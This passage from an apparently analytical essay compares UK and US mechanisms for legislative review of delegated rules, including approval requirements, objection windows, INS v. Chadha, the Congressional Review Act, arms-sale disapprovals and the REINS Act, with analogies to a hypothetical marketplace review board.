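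Liberty, a human rights organisation, challenged the regulations in court. Government lawyers argued that the judges should give great weight to Parliament's approval. Green and Kerr (2024), in *R (Liberty) v. SSHD*, rejected that argument. They explained that courts can strike down instruments that both Houses have approved, partly because Parliament examines instruments less closely than bills and can't amend them. They also declined to assess how thorough the scrutiny had been in this case, because that would have meant marking "Parliament's homework". They held that "more than minor" disruption fell outside any ordinary meaning of "serious", so the Home Secretary had exceeded the power. They quashed the regulations.

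According to Liberty, the quashing order did not take effect while the Government appealed. In May 2025 the Court of Appeal upheld the main ruling. Underhill (2025), in *The National Council for Civil Liberties, R (on the application of)*, reasoned that "minor" implies a low threshold and "serious" a high one, and that the two can't overlap. The Law Gazette reported that the court disagreed with the earlier judges on consultation, finding that the Home Office had acted lawfully in consulting only policing bodies. The Government chose not to appeal again, and in June Liberty (2025) called for an urgent review of arrests and convictions under the regulations, which had been in use for about two years.

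The regulations had also allowed the police to consider the cumulative effect of several protests, and the High Court accepted that this was within the Home Secretary's power. Parliament has since passed the Crime and Policing Act 2026, which requires senior officers to take cumulative disruption into account. That duty came into force on 29 June 2026, according to Hodge Jones & Allen's *Understanding Your Protest Rights Under the Crime and Policing Act 2026*.

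This case suggests that an approval requirement does not reliably keep out rules that go beyond what the reviewer authorised. Both Houses knew the objections when they voted, so neglect was not the problem. But the courts were deciding whether the 2022 Act allowed the regulations, not whether Parliament wanted them in 2023. A majority of MPs evidently did want them. The Lords had rejected the same changes four months earlier and still had doubts, but chose not to use their veto.

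The affirmative procedure guaranteed a vote in each House and kept the regulations out of force for seven weeks after the Government laid them. Under the negative procedure, they could have taken effect after three weeks or sooner, and the Commons might never have voted. The text would probably have been the same under either procedure. One case can't show how often this happens, and people are more likely to study an instrument that ended up in court than one that worked as intended.

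### What required approval still secures

Defenders of the affirmative procedure can reply that it secures a minister's explanation, a debate and a recorded decision even when the result is not in doubt. In the 2023–24 session, the Commons held approval debates on 160 instruments, 154 of them in committee. Opponents of a negative instrument have to press for a debate and a decision.

Ministers who have to defend an instrument in Parliament also leave a public account of what it is meant to do, which can matter long afterwards. In the public order case, both courts treated Atkins's assurance that the threshold would not change as confirming their reading of the law, although Atkins gave it in a debate on the bill rather than on an instrument.

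The record of a decision is less useful in routine cases. When the Commons approved four instruments in a row in March 2026, the record for each read only "Question agreed to", with no list of who voted for it. A formal vote, such as the one on the public order regulations, lets constituents see how their MP voted.

Some of the strongest evidence for the affirmative procedure concerns how drafts are prepared before they reach Parliament. The Joint Committee on Statutory Instruments' *Scrutinising Statutory Instruments*, published in April 2026, covers 1,324 instruments from the 2024–26 session. The committee drew Parliament's attention to 138 of them, most often for defective drafting or poor legislative practice. Only one of the 138 was a draft affirmative instrument. If the session included even 200 such drafts, the committee would have reported about 21 of them at its average rate.

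The committee's explanation is that departments routinely send affirmative drafts to its lawyers, who can point out mistakes before ministers lay the drafts. This check benefits legal and technical quality rather than policy, and the benefit seems to depend more on having a draft to correct than on the vote that follows. Departments could send negative instruments for the same check before signing them, without Parliament having to approve each one.

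A problem found after laying is also easier to fix in a draft. Until the minister signs the draft, the Government can withdraw it, revise it and lay it again, whereas correcting a negative instrument that is already law takes a second instrument.

### Government control of votes and time

An objection window relies on objectors being able to get a decision before it closes. In the Commons, that usually depends on whether the Government allots time for the prayer, which is the motion to annul the instrument.

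*Why MPs need our proposals to reform the delegated legislation system* (Fowler, 2023) describes two instruments that the Commons did not debate before the time for overturning them ran out. One concerned checks on goods moving between Great Britain and Northern Ireland, and 20 MPs signed a motion against it. The other was an order blocking a Scottish bill on gender recognition. Fifty-two MPs from five parties signed the motion against the order, including 42 of the 45 Scottish National Party MPs. The Commons held an emergency debate on the Government's decision to block the bill, but not on the order itself.

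Between December 2019 and March 2023, MPs tabled motions against 28 negative instruments, and the Commons debated 11 of them. All but one of the debated motions carried the Leader of the Opposition's name. Five of the eight instruments debated in the 2019–21 session were debated only after the 40 days had passed, which could make the debate almost pointless.

If ministers send a negative instrument to a committee, its members again debate a motion that they have considered it. Fowler points out that MPs who oppose the instrument must therefore vote that they have not considered it, even though they have just done so.

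Under the affirmative procedure, the Government can't get an instrument through by withholding debating time, because the instrument needs a vote. But the Government also schedules that vote and normally has enough MPs to win it, so an instrument it wants normally gets through the Commons under either default. An approval requirement still takes some of ministers' time and obliges them to keep the support of their own MPs, which matters most when they have a small majority or none. Three of the seven rejections remaining on the Hansard list came between February 1977 and November 1978, when the Labour government lacked a secure majority.

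The Lords are freer to act than the Commons, because the Government doesn't control their timetable in the same way and they usually find time to debate prayers. Peers debated the Northern Ireland instrument for almost two hours. They can also pass a motion of regret, which criticises an instrument without stopping it. Their main constraint is a convention that they reject instruments only in exceptional circumstances. When they held up the tax credit cuts in 2015, the Government commissioned a review that recommended letting the Commons override them, so peers may reasonably hesitate to use their veto if they expect to lose it as a result.

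The Constitution Committee wrote that, without a real risk of defeat or any power to amend, Parliament was doing "little more than rubber-stamping" the Government's secondary legislation. This criticism covered both affirmative and negative instruments.

The UK record is therefore a poor guide to what an independent reviewer would do under either default. The board in the marketplace example sets its own agenda and has no obligations to the agent body. If the agent body could decide when the board met or which members reviewed each rule, it would have some of the advantages that ministers have, even if its rules required approval.

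The Hansard Society has proposed removing some of the government's advantages. A parliamentary committee would decide which instruments needed active approval after ministers had laid them, whereas now the procedure is set by an Act that might be decades old. In the Commons, permanent committees would replace the ones that whips assemble for a single instrument, and MPs could amend the motions they debated. Ministers could no longer prevent a debate on a contentious instrument by refusing to schedule one, although a government with a loyal majority would still win the vote.

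## Waiting periods and disapproval votes in the United States

At Westminster, either House can annul a negative instrument by a simple majority without anyone else's consent. Congress had a similar power, called the legislative veto, over many executive decisions for about fifty years, until the Supreme Court ended it in 1983. Since then Congress has had to pass a law to stop a delegated rule, and a law normally needs the signature of the President, whose administration usually wrote the rule.

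### The legislative veto and *INS v. Chadha*

Congress wrote legislative vetoes into the same statutes that gave the executive its powers. Some required a vote in both Houses, some required a vote in one, and some let a single committee decide. The U.S. Supreme Court's *INS v. Chadha* (1983) quotes a count of 295 such procedures in 196 statutes passed between 1932 and 1975, with more than half of the procedures dating from the 1970s.

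Fisher (1993) points out in *The Legislative Veto* that Presidents asked for this arrangement. Herbert Hoover wanted power to reorganise government departments and expected Congress to ignore or rewrite an ordinary bill. Under the law he obtained in 1932, his plans took effect after 60 days unless one House objected. Several later Presidents doubted that such clauses were constitutional but signed the bills because Congress would not grant the powers without them.

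The case that ended the practice concerned the deportation of Jagdish Rai Chadha, a student born in Kenya who overstayed his US visa in 1972. Two years later an immigration judge found that deporting him would cause extreme hardship and suspended the deportation. Either House had until 19 December 1975 to object. If neither did, the government would cancel the proceedings and Chadha could stay. On 12 December the chairman of the House immigration subcommittee, Representative Eilberg, introduced a resolution against Chadha and five other people. The House passed it four days later.

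Members voted on the resolution without debate and without recording their votes, though it had not been printed or shown to them. Eilberg told them only that the committee had reviewed 340 cases and found that these six did not meet the legal requirements, particularly on hardship. A year earlier, another member had asked Eilberg whether a similar resolution simply confirmed what the Attorney General intended to do. Eilberg largely agreed, although it overruled the Attorney General.

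The committee may have had good reasons, but the rest of the House could not judge them. Members can therefore object to a rule with as little attention as they approve one. The marketplace calculation assumed that the board never rejects a good rule by mistake, so the board lost no good rules under an objection window. If it accepted one member's list of objections on trust, it would reject some good rules.

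The Supreme Court based its decision on the vote's legal effect, not on the House's carelessness. It reasoned that the vote had changed the legal rights of someone outside Congress, since Chadha would otherwise have stayed in the country. Without the veto clause, Congress could have required his deportation only by legislating, and the Constitution requires legislation to pass both Houses and go to the President. The House had acted alone. Justice Lewis Powell agreed with the result but wanted a narrower ruling, arguing that the House had acted like a court by deciding individual cases. Two weeks later the Court also struck down a two-House veto over Federal Trade Commission rules, because it still bypassed the President.

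The Court left the Attorney General's power to suspend deportations in place, and the Congressional Research Service reports that courts have generally preserved the powers attached to other vetoes too. Congress had granted these powers on the condition that it could cancel particular decisions, so the executive now held most of them without that condition. But federal courts held that a presidential power to defer spending was invalid along with the congressional veto attached to it. Drafters can also write into a statute that a power ends if a court strikes down the check on it.

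Fisher describes the problem that remained, which members of the House had foreseen in 1938. They could delegate a power by an ordinary majority, but if the President vetoed their cancellation of a decision, they would need a much larger majority to override him. The marketplace board needs nobody's signature, so it is closer to the House before 1983 than to Congress today.

### How a waiting period works

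The Court had no objection to report-and-wait provisions, since Congress can stop an action under them only by passing a law. The effect of these provisions depends largely on which days count toward the wait. Most large arms sales must wait 30 calendar days, including days when Congress is in recess. The executive could notify Congress of a sale on 1 August and complete the wait before members returned in September. When only days Congress is sitting count, an adjournment can delay a rule. In 1976, Congress adjourned two days before the Federal Election Commission's rules could take effect.

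A statute also has to specify when the period begins. The Congressional Review Act gives Congress a set period to review a rule after receiving it, but does not define receipt. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, found that agencies often do not know when the period began, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *The Continued Evolution of the Congressional Review Act* (2026).

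Most report-and-wait provisions forbid the executive to act during the wait. If a statute lets the whole action take effect immediately, the provision becomes little more than a duty to report. Some statutes fall in between. For example, a President who asks Congress to cancel spending it has already authorised can sometimes withhold the money while Congress considers the request.

Even a long waiting period may be too short for Congress to pass an ordinary law, so many statutes add fast-track procedures. These can take a resolution out of a committee that has not acted on it, give it priority on the floor, and limit debate and amendments. They matter most in the Senate, where a minority can otherwise block most legislation by refusing to end debate. The procedures can also differ between the two chambers. Under the arms-sales law, a senator can try to force a resolution out of committee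 after ten days, or five for government sales to close allies. House members have no such power, so a House committee can block a resolution by not acting on it.

Some statutes let Congress extend the waiting period. Under one, a 30-day wait lengthens if both Houses pass a disapproval resolution, so that the executive cannot proceed while the President considers it. If the President vetoes the resolution, the wait lengthens again to give Congress time to attempt an override. The Congressional Research Service considers it unsettled whether these extensions are constitutional, because Congress is prolonging a legal restriction without passing a law.

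Lower courts have ruled both ways on related arrangements. Under a 1984 law, a company that loses a government contract can complain to the head of the GAO, which generally pauses the contract. Two appeals courts upheld this law. A third struck down a review board, composed almost entirely of members of Congress, that could delay decisions by the authority running Washington's airports. That court distinguished the contracting law mainly because an outside party's complaint triggered the pause and the executive could override it in urgent cases. The contracting law lets affected parties both report a problem and create time for it to be investigated.

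Combined procedures let Congress end a wait early by approving the action. Some allow an amendment that turns a disapproval resolution into an approval, or the reverse. Hoover's 1932 law included an early combined procedure. These procedures reduce delay when Congress clearly supports an action, but they remain objection windows because the action goes ahead if Congress never votes.

### The Congressional Review Act

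The Congressional Review Act of 1996 requires agencies to send rules to Congress before the rules take effect. Major rules must normally wait 60 days, while others can take effect on their usual schedule. A member then has 60 working days to introduce a resolution of disapproval. If the Senate votes within 60 of its own working days, it can pass the resolution by a simple majority.

If the session ends before the 60 days have run, the full period starts again on the 15th day of the next session (Hart-Curran 2026, in *The Congressional Review Act in 2025*). Because Congress sits irregularly, the Congress that met in January 2025 could object to rules that agencies had sent as far back as 16 August 2024.

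Presidents had signed 42 disapprovals by December 2025 and vetoed 17, according to Ballotpedia's *Federal agency rules repealed under the Congressional Review Act*. The breakdown by presidency comes from Ballotpedia's *Trump signs more Congressional Review Act resolutions in 2025* (2025):

| President | Disapprovals passed by Congress | Signed | Vetoed |
|---|---|---|---|
| George W. Bush | 1 | 1 | 0 |
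| Barack Obama | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Donald Trump, first term | 17 | 16 | 1 |
| Joe Biden | 14 | 3 | 11 |
| Donald Trump, second term to December 2025 | 22 | 22 | 0 |
| Total | 59 | 42 | 17 |

Bush signed his disapproval in 2001, Biden signed three in 2021, and Trump signed 14 in the first four months of his first term. All 22 disapprovals from Trump's second term date from 2025. Agencies had sent Congress 91,730 rules by June 2025, so 42 disapprovals come to about one per 2,200 rules, or 0.05%. That is close to the rough figure of 0.03% for instruments before the UK Parliament. Such low rates are weak evidence about control over delegated rules in either country.

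Of the 42 actions that Congress overturned, 41 came from a previous President's administration, according to a tally of the cases described in The Regulatory Review's *The Weaponization of the Congressional Review Act in 2025*. The exception was a rule that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, an independent agency, issued in Trump's first year. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Congress Reviewed* (2025) explains that the Act is most powerful when one party takes the presidency from the other and controls both Houses. The new President then has no reason to protect the old rules.

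For most of a presidency, a rule the President supports will survive even if a majority in both Houses votes against it. Congress can use the objection window effectively only when voters replace the President, and then mainly against rules from the previous administration's last months.

Agencies plan around the carry-over period. The Biden administration finished its most important rules early in 2024, before the period began. According to the Regulatory Review's analysis, agencies issued more than 100 major rules during that period that were not subject to court-supervised settlements. Congress overturned only two of them. White House officials had assessed how likely Congress was to disapprove each late rule before deciding whether to let it go forward. Five of the 13 rules that Congress overturned through the carry-over had court-ordered deadlines, which prevented agencies from choosing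 a safer date.

Co-author Richard Revesz ran the White House office that managed this timing, so he was partly judging his own work. Republicans may also have had little interest in overturning many of the surviving rules. Even so, the Act's effect on when agencies issued rules seems clearer than its effect on what the rules contained. That gives Congress little control over policy, because an agency can issue the same rule six months earlier.

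### Objecting to old decisions

The other nine disapprovals of 2025 were of actions that had never been sent to Congress because the agencies did not consider them rules. The period for objecting starts only when an action is submitted, so it cannot expire for an action that nobody submits.

Six were management plans for federal land, the oldest from 2022. Members of Congress asked the GAO whether the plans were rules, and the period for disapproving them began when it decided that they were. The other three were waivers that let California set stricter vehicle emissions standards. The GAO and the Senate parliamentarian both concluded that the waivers were not rules, but the Senate voted that they were, and Congress disapproved them. Courts have generally refused to examine whether agencies complied with the Act, although California is challenging the disapprovals on constitutional grounds.

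In April 2026 both Houses of Congress voted to overturn a mining ban that the Interior Department had imposed more than three years earlier in part of Minnesota's Superior National Forest. The GW Regulatory Studies Center advises agencies that want protection from late objections to notify Congress even of guidance documents and land orders. Disapproval also bars an agency from reissuing substantially the same rule.

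These cases show a weakness in any objection window that covers only "rules". If the marketplace's agent body could call a binding instruction "guidance" and not send it to the board, the instruction would go unreviewed until someone noticed. But users could not rely on the rules they had followed if the board could reopen anything by deciding years later that it had been a rule. Requiring the agent body to submit every binding instruction, whatever its name, would avoid both problems but give the board more to review.

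### After the 2026 midterm elections

Democrats won both Houses in November 2026, while Trump remains President (CBS News, *What Trump's final 2 years in office will look like*, 2026). They can therefore expect to pass disapprovals of his administration's rules from January 2027, including rules carried over from late 2026, but Trump can veto the disapprovals. By 8 November Democrats had won at least 54 Senate seats and 254 House seats (Washington Policy Review, *So, About That Election*, 2026). Even if they won every undecided race, they would be well short of the two-thirds they need to override him.

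The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Implications of the Midterms for the Congressional Review Act* (2026) suggests that the Act may take on a different role under the new Congress, most likely publicity. Fast-track procedures let Democrats put senators on record about an unpopular rule and make Trump defend it with a veto. Republicans used the Act in much the same way under Biden, whose vetoes of 11 disapproval resolutions in 2023 and 2024 preserved the rules.

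Disapprovals could succeed again in 2029 if a Democrat wins the presidency and the party keeps Congress. The Trump administration would then have the same reason Biden's had to finish important rules before the last months of its term.

### Disapproving arms sales

Arms sales provide a longer record of objections, though they are individual executive decisions and not delegated rules. Under the Arms Export Control Act, the President must notify Congress of sales above certain values, such as $14 million for major defence equipment, and then wait 30 days before proceeding. For sales to NATO members and five other allies, the wait is 15 days and the value thresholds are higher.

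Members introduced 298 resolutions against arms sales between 1974 and December 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Fact Sheet* (2024). Of these, 171 were concurrent resolutions, which need the approval of both Houses but not the President's, and none of them passed both Houses. The closest attempt was in 1981, when the House voted 301 to 111 to block the sale of surveillance aircraft to Saudi Arabia but the Senate voted 52 to 48 to allow it. *Chadha* made concurrent resolutions of this kind unenforceable, and in 1986 Congress replaced them with joint resolutions, which go to the President.

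Six joint resolutions passed both Houses. One, in 1985, became law and led President Reagan to postpone a sale to Jordan. Presidents vetoed the other five, and Congress overrode none, though the Senate fell one vote short in both 1986 and 1989. The Congressional Research Service does not count the Jordan postponement as a blocked sale, so by its count Congress has never blocked a sale through a disapproval resolution.

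The President's veto explains the last five failures, but not why 171 resolutions that did not need a signature also failed. Many members may have supported the sales. Others may have preferred to bargain over the details, and Presidents may have dropped proposals that would have lost.

Presidents can also waive the waiting period by declaring an emergency. In 2019 the Trump administration did so for 22 transfers to Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Jordan. The Senate passed resolutions against all 22, and the House passed three of them, which Trump vetoed. In March 2026 the administration declared emergencies again for sales to Israel, the Emirates, Jordan and Kuwait, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Arms Sales* (2026). A resolution against sales to the Emirates went to a Senate committee a week after Congress was notified of them, and LegiScan's *Legislative Research*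 lists no further action on it.

In *Made in the U.S.A.*, Giroti (2026) proposes reversing the default, so that arms sales would need a joint resolution of approval. Supporters of a sale would then have to win majorities in both Houses, and the President could no longer save it by vetoing a resolution of disapproval.

### Bargaining during the wait

Arms sales also provide the best evidence that a waiting period can matter even when Congress does not enact a disapproval. Before the Senate vote in 1981, Reagan gave Congress written commitments about the Saudi aircraft. Congress later required him to certify, before the aircraft could be delivered, that those commitments had been met. In 1986 he vetoed a disapproval of missile sales to Saudi Arabia but removed the most controversial part of the package, 200 launchers and 600 reloads for the shoulder-fired Stinger missile. The override failed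 by one vote two weeks later. Both episodes would be classed as defeats for Congress if only blocked sales were counted.

Much of the bargaining over an arms sale happens before the formal review period begins. The State Department informally tells the relevant committees about a planned sale 20 to 40 days before sending the formal notice. If a member raises serious concerns and places a hold on the sale, the department generally does not send the notice. The hold isn't binding, but in practice the department often needs the approval of a few legislators to proceed.

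Committees kept similar influence over spending after *Chadha*. In 1984 Reagan indicated that he would treat committee vetoes in an appropriations law as having no legal effect. One of these vetoes let NASA exceed spending limits on its programmes if the appropriations committees agreed. The House committee responded by threatening to remove both the veto and NASA's permission to exceed the limits, which would have forced the agency to seek a new law each time. As a compromise, NASA's head proposed that Congress take the limits out of the statute and that NASA promise by letter not to exceed them without the committees' approval. Fisher reports that NASA was still keeping the promise in 1993.

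In 1987 the White House budget director objected to a rule that committees had to approve transfers between foreign aid accounts. He backed down, then repeated the challenge in 1988, and Congress removed the administration's power to make transfers. The following year the two sides agreed on a notice procedure with a 15-day review. The administration could legally ignore an objection, but it would probably lose the power again if it did.

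In both cases the committees had leverage because they could withdraw something the agency would need the next year. A waiting period gives a reviewer time to use that leverage but does not create it. Congress continued to write legislative vetoes into statutes after *Chadha*, even though courts would not enforce them. One survey cited by the Congressional Research Service counted nearly 1,000 between that decision and the end of 2013. An agency that depends on a committee for its budget may comply with them anyway.

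ACUS, a federal body that studies agency procedure, made good arguments against relying on this kind of influence when it opposed a general congressional veto over agency rules in *Legislative Veto of Administrative Regulations* (1977). It expected that Congress would ignore most rules but still delay them by an extra two months. The rules Congress did consider would reflect private negotiations more than the evidence the public had submitted. Small oil refiners gained from this kind of negotiation in the 1970s. ACUS also warned that courts might treat Congress's silence as approval and examine the surviving rules less closely.

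The Congressional Review Act limits delay by making only major rules wait. Publishing every objection and the delegate's response would help expose private bargains, though it might also make them harder to reach. The State Department keeps its early talks with the committees confidential to protect relations with the buyer. A marketplace board would rarely have that reason for secrecy, and its users would have a strong interest in knowing who asked for a rule change.

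## The REINS Act and approval of major rules by Congress

Congress can rarely stop a rule that the President supports, because it needs two-thirds of both Houses to override a veto. The Regulations from the Executive in Need of Scrutiny (REINS) Act would remove that obstacle for the most important rules by requiring Congress to approve them before they take effect. Members have introduced versions of it in every Congress since 2009, but none has become law. Two versions have been before Congress since early 2025, H.R. 142 in the House and the more far-reaching S. 485 in the Senate.

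### Which rules would need approval

Under the US Senate text, an agency sending a rule to Congress would have to classify it as major or nonmajor and explain why. The classification would depend on a finding by the head of the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), the White House office that reviews agencies' rules. A rule would be major if the head of OIRA found it likely to have an annual effect on the economy of $100 million or more, to cause a major increase in costs or prices, or to significantly harm such things as competition, employment or innovation. The first test includes benefits as well as costs, so a rule with low costs and large benefits could also need approval.

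The executive would therefore decide which of its own rules went to a vote, and it would have a reason to call a rule nonmajor or split it into parts with economic effects below $100 million each. To guard against this, S. 485 would require agencies to list related actions and their combined economic effect. It would also let anyone who could show potential injury from a rule challenge its nonmajor classification in court, and the judge could strike the rule down or send it to Congress for approval. The bill would give no one a similar right to challenge a rule's classification as major.

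S. 485 also treats guidance documents as rules, and significant guidance documents as major rules. Agencies can avoid review today by not calling an action a rule. The bill would make this harder, though OIRA could exempt whole categories of guidance. Congress would not need to approve monetary policy or rules under the Telecommunications Act of 1996.

### From submission to a vote

Once a major rule reached Congress, the majority leader of each chamber would have to introduce a resolution approving it. A leader who disliked the rule could introduce the resolution "by request" to signal that they did not necessarily support it. The timetable is counted in session days for the Senate and legislative days for the House, which are roughly the days each chamber meets.

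| Step | Senate | House |
|---|---|---|
| Leader introduces the resolution | Within 3 days | Within 3 days |
| Committee loses the resolution if it has not reported it | 15 days after introduction | 15 days after introduction |
| Limit on debate | 2 hours | 1 hour |
| Normal deadline for the vote | 15 days after the resolution leaves committee | Third eligible Thursday (two a month are eligible) |
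| Final deadline for the vote | Day 70 | Day 70 |

Senators could not postpone the resolution. Because debate on it would be limited, a simple majority could approve it, whereas ordinary bills usually need 60 votes to end debate.

If every step took as long as the bill allows, the Senate would vote by day 33. The final deadline is a poor backstop for a House that has missed the earlier ones, because the resolution must become law by the end of day 70. A House that waited until then would leave the President only hours to receive and sign it.

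If no resolution were enacted by that deadline, the rule would fail, and neither House could consider another resolution on the same rule under this procedure until the next Congress. Congress could still pass an ordinary law, as the Congressional Research Service points out, but that would normally need 60 votes in the Senate. An agency could also revise the rule and send it back. S. 485 does not specify how much the rule would have to change to count as a different rule.

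Rules submitted to Congress in roughly the last 60 working days of a session would get a new review period in the next session, as they do under the Congressional Review Act. Under the REINS Act, however, the main effect would be to give a new Congress a chance to approve a rule that the previous one had not acted on.

The President could put a major rule into force for a single period of 90 calendar days without waiting for Congress if the rule was needed for an emergency, national security or criminal law enforcement, or was issued under a statute that implements a trade agreement. Congress would have 70 working days to approve a rule, which can last much longer than 90 calendar days, so a rule could lapse while Congress still had time to approve it. In late 2024, 60 working days took more than four months.

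### Why the forced vote matters

If a rule needs approval but no vote is guaranteed, whoever controls the timetable can block it. In the Commons that is usually the Government, which wants its instruments to pass. In Congress, the committee chair or majority leader who sets the schedule may belong to the party that opposes the President. A chair could block a rule that most members supported by leaving it off the agenda. S. 485 would force a vote, so opponents would need a majority to defeat the rule.

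The guarantee is weak, however, because each House could still change its own procedure. A majority that wanted to block a popular rule without voting against it could suspend the deadline. The majority's opponents could attack the suspension as a vote against the rule, but the public would find the connection harder to follow. No one could sue over a missed vote either, because the bill bars judicial review of any "omission" under the procedure.

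A missed vote would also block a rule, just as a defeat would. The only self-enforcing remedy would be to let a rule take effect when a chamber missed its deadline, which would turn the approval requirement back into an objection window.

### How many votes a rule would need

Changing the default would matter most for rules the President supports. The following numbers are for votes in which all 100 senators and 435 representatives take part and the Vice President, who breaks ties in the Senate, sides with the President.

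| President's position | Objection window: rule survives with | Approval required: rule survives with |
|---|---|---|
| Supports the rule | 34 senators or 146 representatives | 50 senators and 218 representatives |
| Opposes the rule | 51 senators or 218 representatives | 67 senators and 290 representatives |

Overriding the President's veto of a disapproval takes 67 senators and 290 representatives, so either 34 senators or 146 representatives can sustain the veto and save the rule. Under an approval requirement, the President can sign the approval but can't save the rule if either chamber lacks the votes to pass it.

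From January 2027, Republicans will hold at most 46 Senate seats and 181 House seats, more than enough to protect the Trump administration's rules from disapproval. If those rules needed congressional approval, the Democratic majority in either chamber could block them.

The second row covers rules from an earlier administration or from an independent agency whose policy the President does not control. Here an approval requirement would strengthen the President. Today a President who dislikes an independent agency's rule needs both Houses to pass a disapproval resolution that the President can then sign. Under S. 485, the President could veto the approval of any major rule from such an agency, and the rule's supporters would need two-thirds of both Houses to override the veto. For these rules, the bill would transfer power from the agencies to the President, in addition to the transfer from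 the executive to Congress that its supporters usually describe.

### Making rules and repealing them

S. 485 exempts "deregulatory actions" from the approval procedure. The exemption applies to rules identified as deregulatory in a federal agenda published by the White House budget director, who would also set the standards for what qualifies. The bill defines a deregulatory action as the repeal, replacement or modification of an existing regulatory action, and does not require the change to make a rule less burdensome. Representative Kat Cammack, the lead House sponsor, has described the exemption more narrowly, as covering the withdrawal of "costly or burdensome rules".

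The exemption also removes the fast-track procedure that Congress now has for disapproving these actions. Under current law, if an agency repeals a major limit on air pollution, Congress can use the Congressional Review Act to object, although the President can veto the objection. Under H.R. 142, which does not contain the exemption, the repeal would be a major rule and would need approval from both Houses. Under S. 485, the repeal would need no approval, and Congress could stop it only by passing a law through the ordinary process.

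So an agency could repeal the limit on its own authority, but a later administration that wanted it back would need a majority in both Houses. Over several changes of government, major rules would tend to disappear. (Read literally, S. 485 might block deregulatory rules altogether, because the exemption does not cover the separate section that forbids major rules to take effect without approval. A court would probably follow the evident purpose instead.)

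One defense of a one-sided default is that only regulations need the consent of elected representatives, because regulations restrict people while repeals free them. S. 485's statement of purpose suggests this view when it says the bill aims to make Congress "accountable to the American people for the laws imposed upon them". But a repeal also uses delegated power, and it can harm the people the old rule protected. If voters should be able to hold members of Congress responsible for a $100 million rule, it is hard to see why they should not be able to do so for its repeal.

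The bill would also apply the approval requirement to existing rules. Every year for ten years, each agency would send Congress at least a tenth of its existing major rules. A single resolution would cover the agency's batch for the year, though any member could move for a separate resolution on a particular rule. Members could also propose conditions for approving an existing rule, but not a new one. Any existing rule that Congress had not approved after ten years would lapse.

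Newly approved rules would apparently also expire after ten years unless Congress extended them, although the clause that sets when the ten years begin refers to an extension, not to the original approval. An agency could not reissue an expired rule in substantially the same form unless a new law specifically allowed it. Existing rules would end if Congress did not act, so an agency could lose a rule that had worked well for decades because the two Houses disagreed about the batch of rules that included it.

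Nonmajor rules would stay under an objection window much like the present one. Members would have 60 days to introduce a disapproval resolution, 30 senators could force it out of committee, and the President could veto it. The Senate could debate the resolution for up to ten hours, compared with two hours for a resolution approving a major rule.

### From 2009 to the 2025 budget bill

Lloyd Rogers, a Tea Party activist, took the idea for the act to Representative Geoff Davis of Kentucky in 2009, according to Ballotpedia's *REINS Act*. Rogers wanted to require congressional approval of every rule that made citizens or state and local governments spend money. Davis introduced the first bill that October, and Republicans included the proposal in their 2010 election programme.

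The House passed a version of the REINS Act in each of the four Congresses between 2011 and January 2019. The Senate never did, though its homeland security committee approved the bill twice, most recently by 8 votes to 5 in July 2020. In June 2023 the House passed it again, by 221 votes to 210. House Republicans also put the provisions into a bill to raise the federal debt ceiling that year, but the law that eventually raised the ceiling did not include them.

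Support for approval requirements can depend on who is making the rules. In 2018 Senator Pat Toomey secured a requirement similar to the REINS Act's in a bill on the committee that screens foreign investments for security risks. The Trump administration objected that the bill could leave the committee unable to issue regulations.

In September 2024, sponsors added the exemption for deregulatory actions and the provisions on guidance and lawsuits. After Republicans won control of Congress and the presidency, they looked for a way to avoid the Senate's 60-vote requirement. In February 2025, the Senate approved an amendment by Senator Mike Lee that set up a budget reserve fund for the REINS Act. The vote was 53 to 47 along party lines, according to Axios' *GOP faces tough road for rule-busting REINS Act* (2025).

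The main attempt to enact REINS Act provisions used budget reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass tax and spending changes by a simple majority. Under the Byrd rule, senators can have provisions removed from such a bill if they affect the budget only incidentally. The House Judiciary Committee tried to satisfy the Byrd rule by requiring congressional approval only for major rules that increased revenue, and it approved its part of the bill 23 to 17 (Ballotpedia's *House Judiciary’s budget reconciliation bill considers REINS Act provisions*). House leaders removed the REINS provisions before the House passed the bill in May.

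Lee then tried to add a version he called "budgetary REINS" to the Senate's bill. He redrafted it several times, but the Senate parliamentarian, Elizabeth MacDonough, ruled against it, and the budget bill became law without it. *GOP renews deregulation push despite megalaw loss* (Davidson, 2025) found that Lee was the only senator who pressed for the measure. Even Paul, who sponsors S. 485 and chairs the committee responsible for it, left it out of his committee's part of the bill because he considered it policy rather than budget.

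Supporters turned next to annual spending bills. A House spending bill for 2026 would have barred new rules that the White House expected to cost more than $100 million. The summary of the final law in the House Appropriations Committee's *Financial Services and General Government Appropriations Act, 2026* does not list the measure. The committee tried again in April 2026, when it approved a 2027 spending bill by 34 votes to 28. The committee's *Financial Services and General Government Appropriations Bill, 2027* (2026) describes that bill as "codifying" the REINS Act.

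The separate bills have made little progress. In August 2026, the bill tracker Modern Action still listed H.R. 142 as in committee. A House bill from January that would extend the approval requirement to major executive orders also went to committee, according to Congress Docket's *H.R. 6971* (2026). In August, the Senate committee that holds S. 485 scheduled a vote on a more modest bill, which would let Congress disapprove several actions in one resolution (Quiñones, *Committee sets vote on regulations, permitting bills*, 2026).

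All these bills will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress enacts them first. Democrats, who will then control both Houses, have mostly opposed requiring congressional approval, although it would give them a great deal of power over the Trump administration's new rules. S. 485 would exempt most of the administration's repeals from the requirement.

### Accountability, expertise and gridlock

Supporters mainly argue that elected members should answer for rules that have the force of law. Law professor Jonathan Adler wrote in 2011 that delegation to agencies was not going away, and that the REINS Act offered a "measured" way to restore political control over major decisions. Joseph Postell of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research group, argued in 2023 that voting on such rules followed from the principle of self-government. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, which favours less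 regulation, argued in 2016 that because members face voters every few years, they are less likely to let an unpopular rule stand if they must publicly approve it.

That last point depends on how the Houses vote. S. 485 requires a vote but not a record of how each member voted. A fifth of the members present can demand a recorded vote in either House, and they probably would on a controversial rule. Congress might approve routine rules one after another without debate, as the House of Commons does.

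The Competitive Enterprise Institute also predicted that most major rules, perhaps all, would still pass. If so, either agencies would change their drafts to suit Congress, or the requirement would do little more than add a vote. Opponents fear that many rules would fail. The AFL-CIO, the largest US federation of trade unions, objected that the bill would let politics override scientific judgment (AFL-CIO). The Office of Management and Budget argued in 2023 that the bill would add a slow and unnecessary step before agencies could provide safeguards that Congress had already required.

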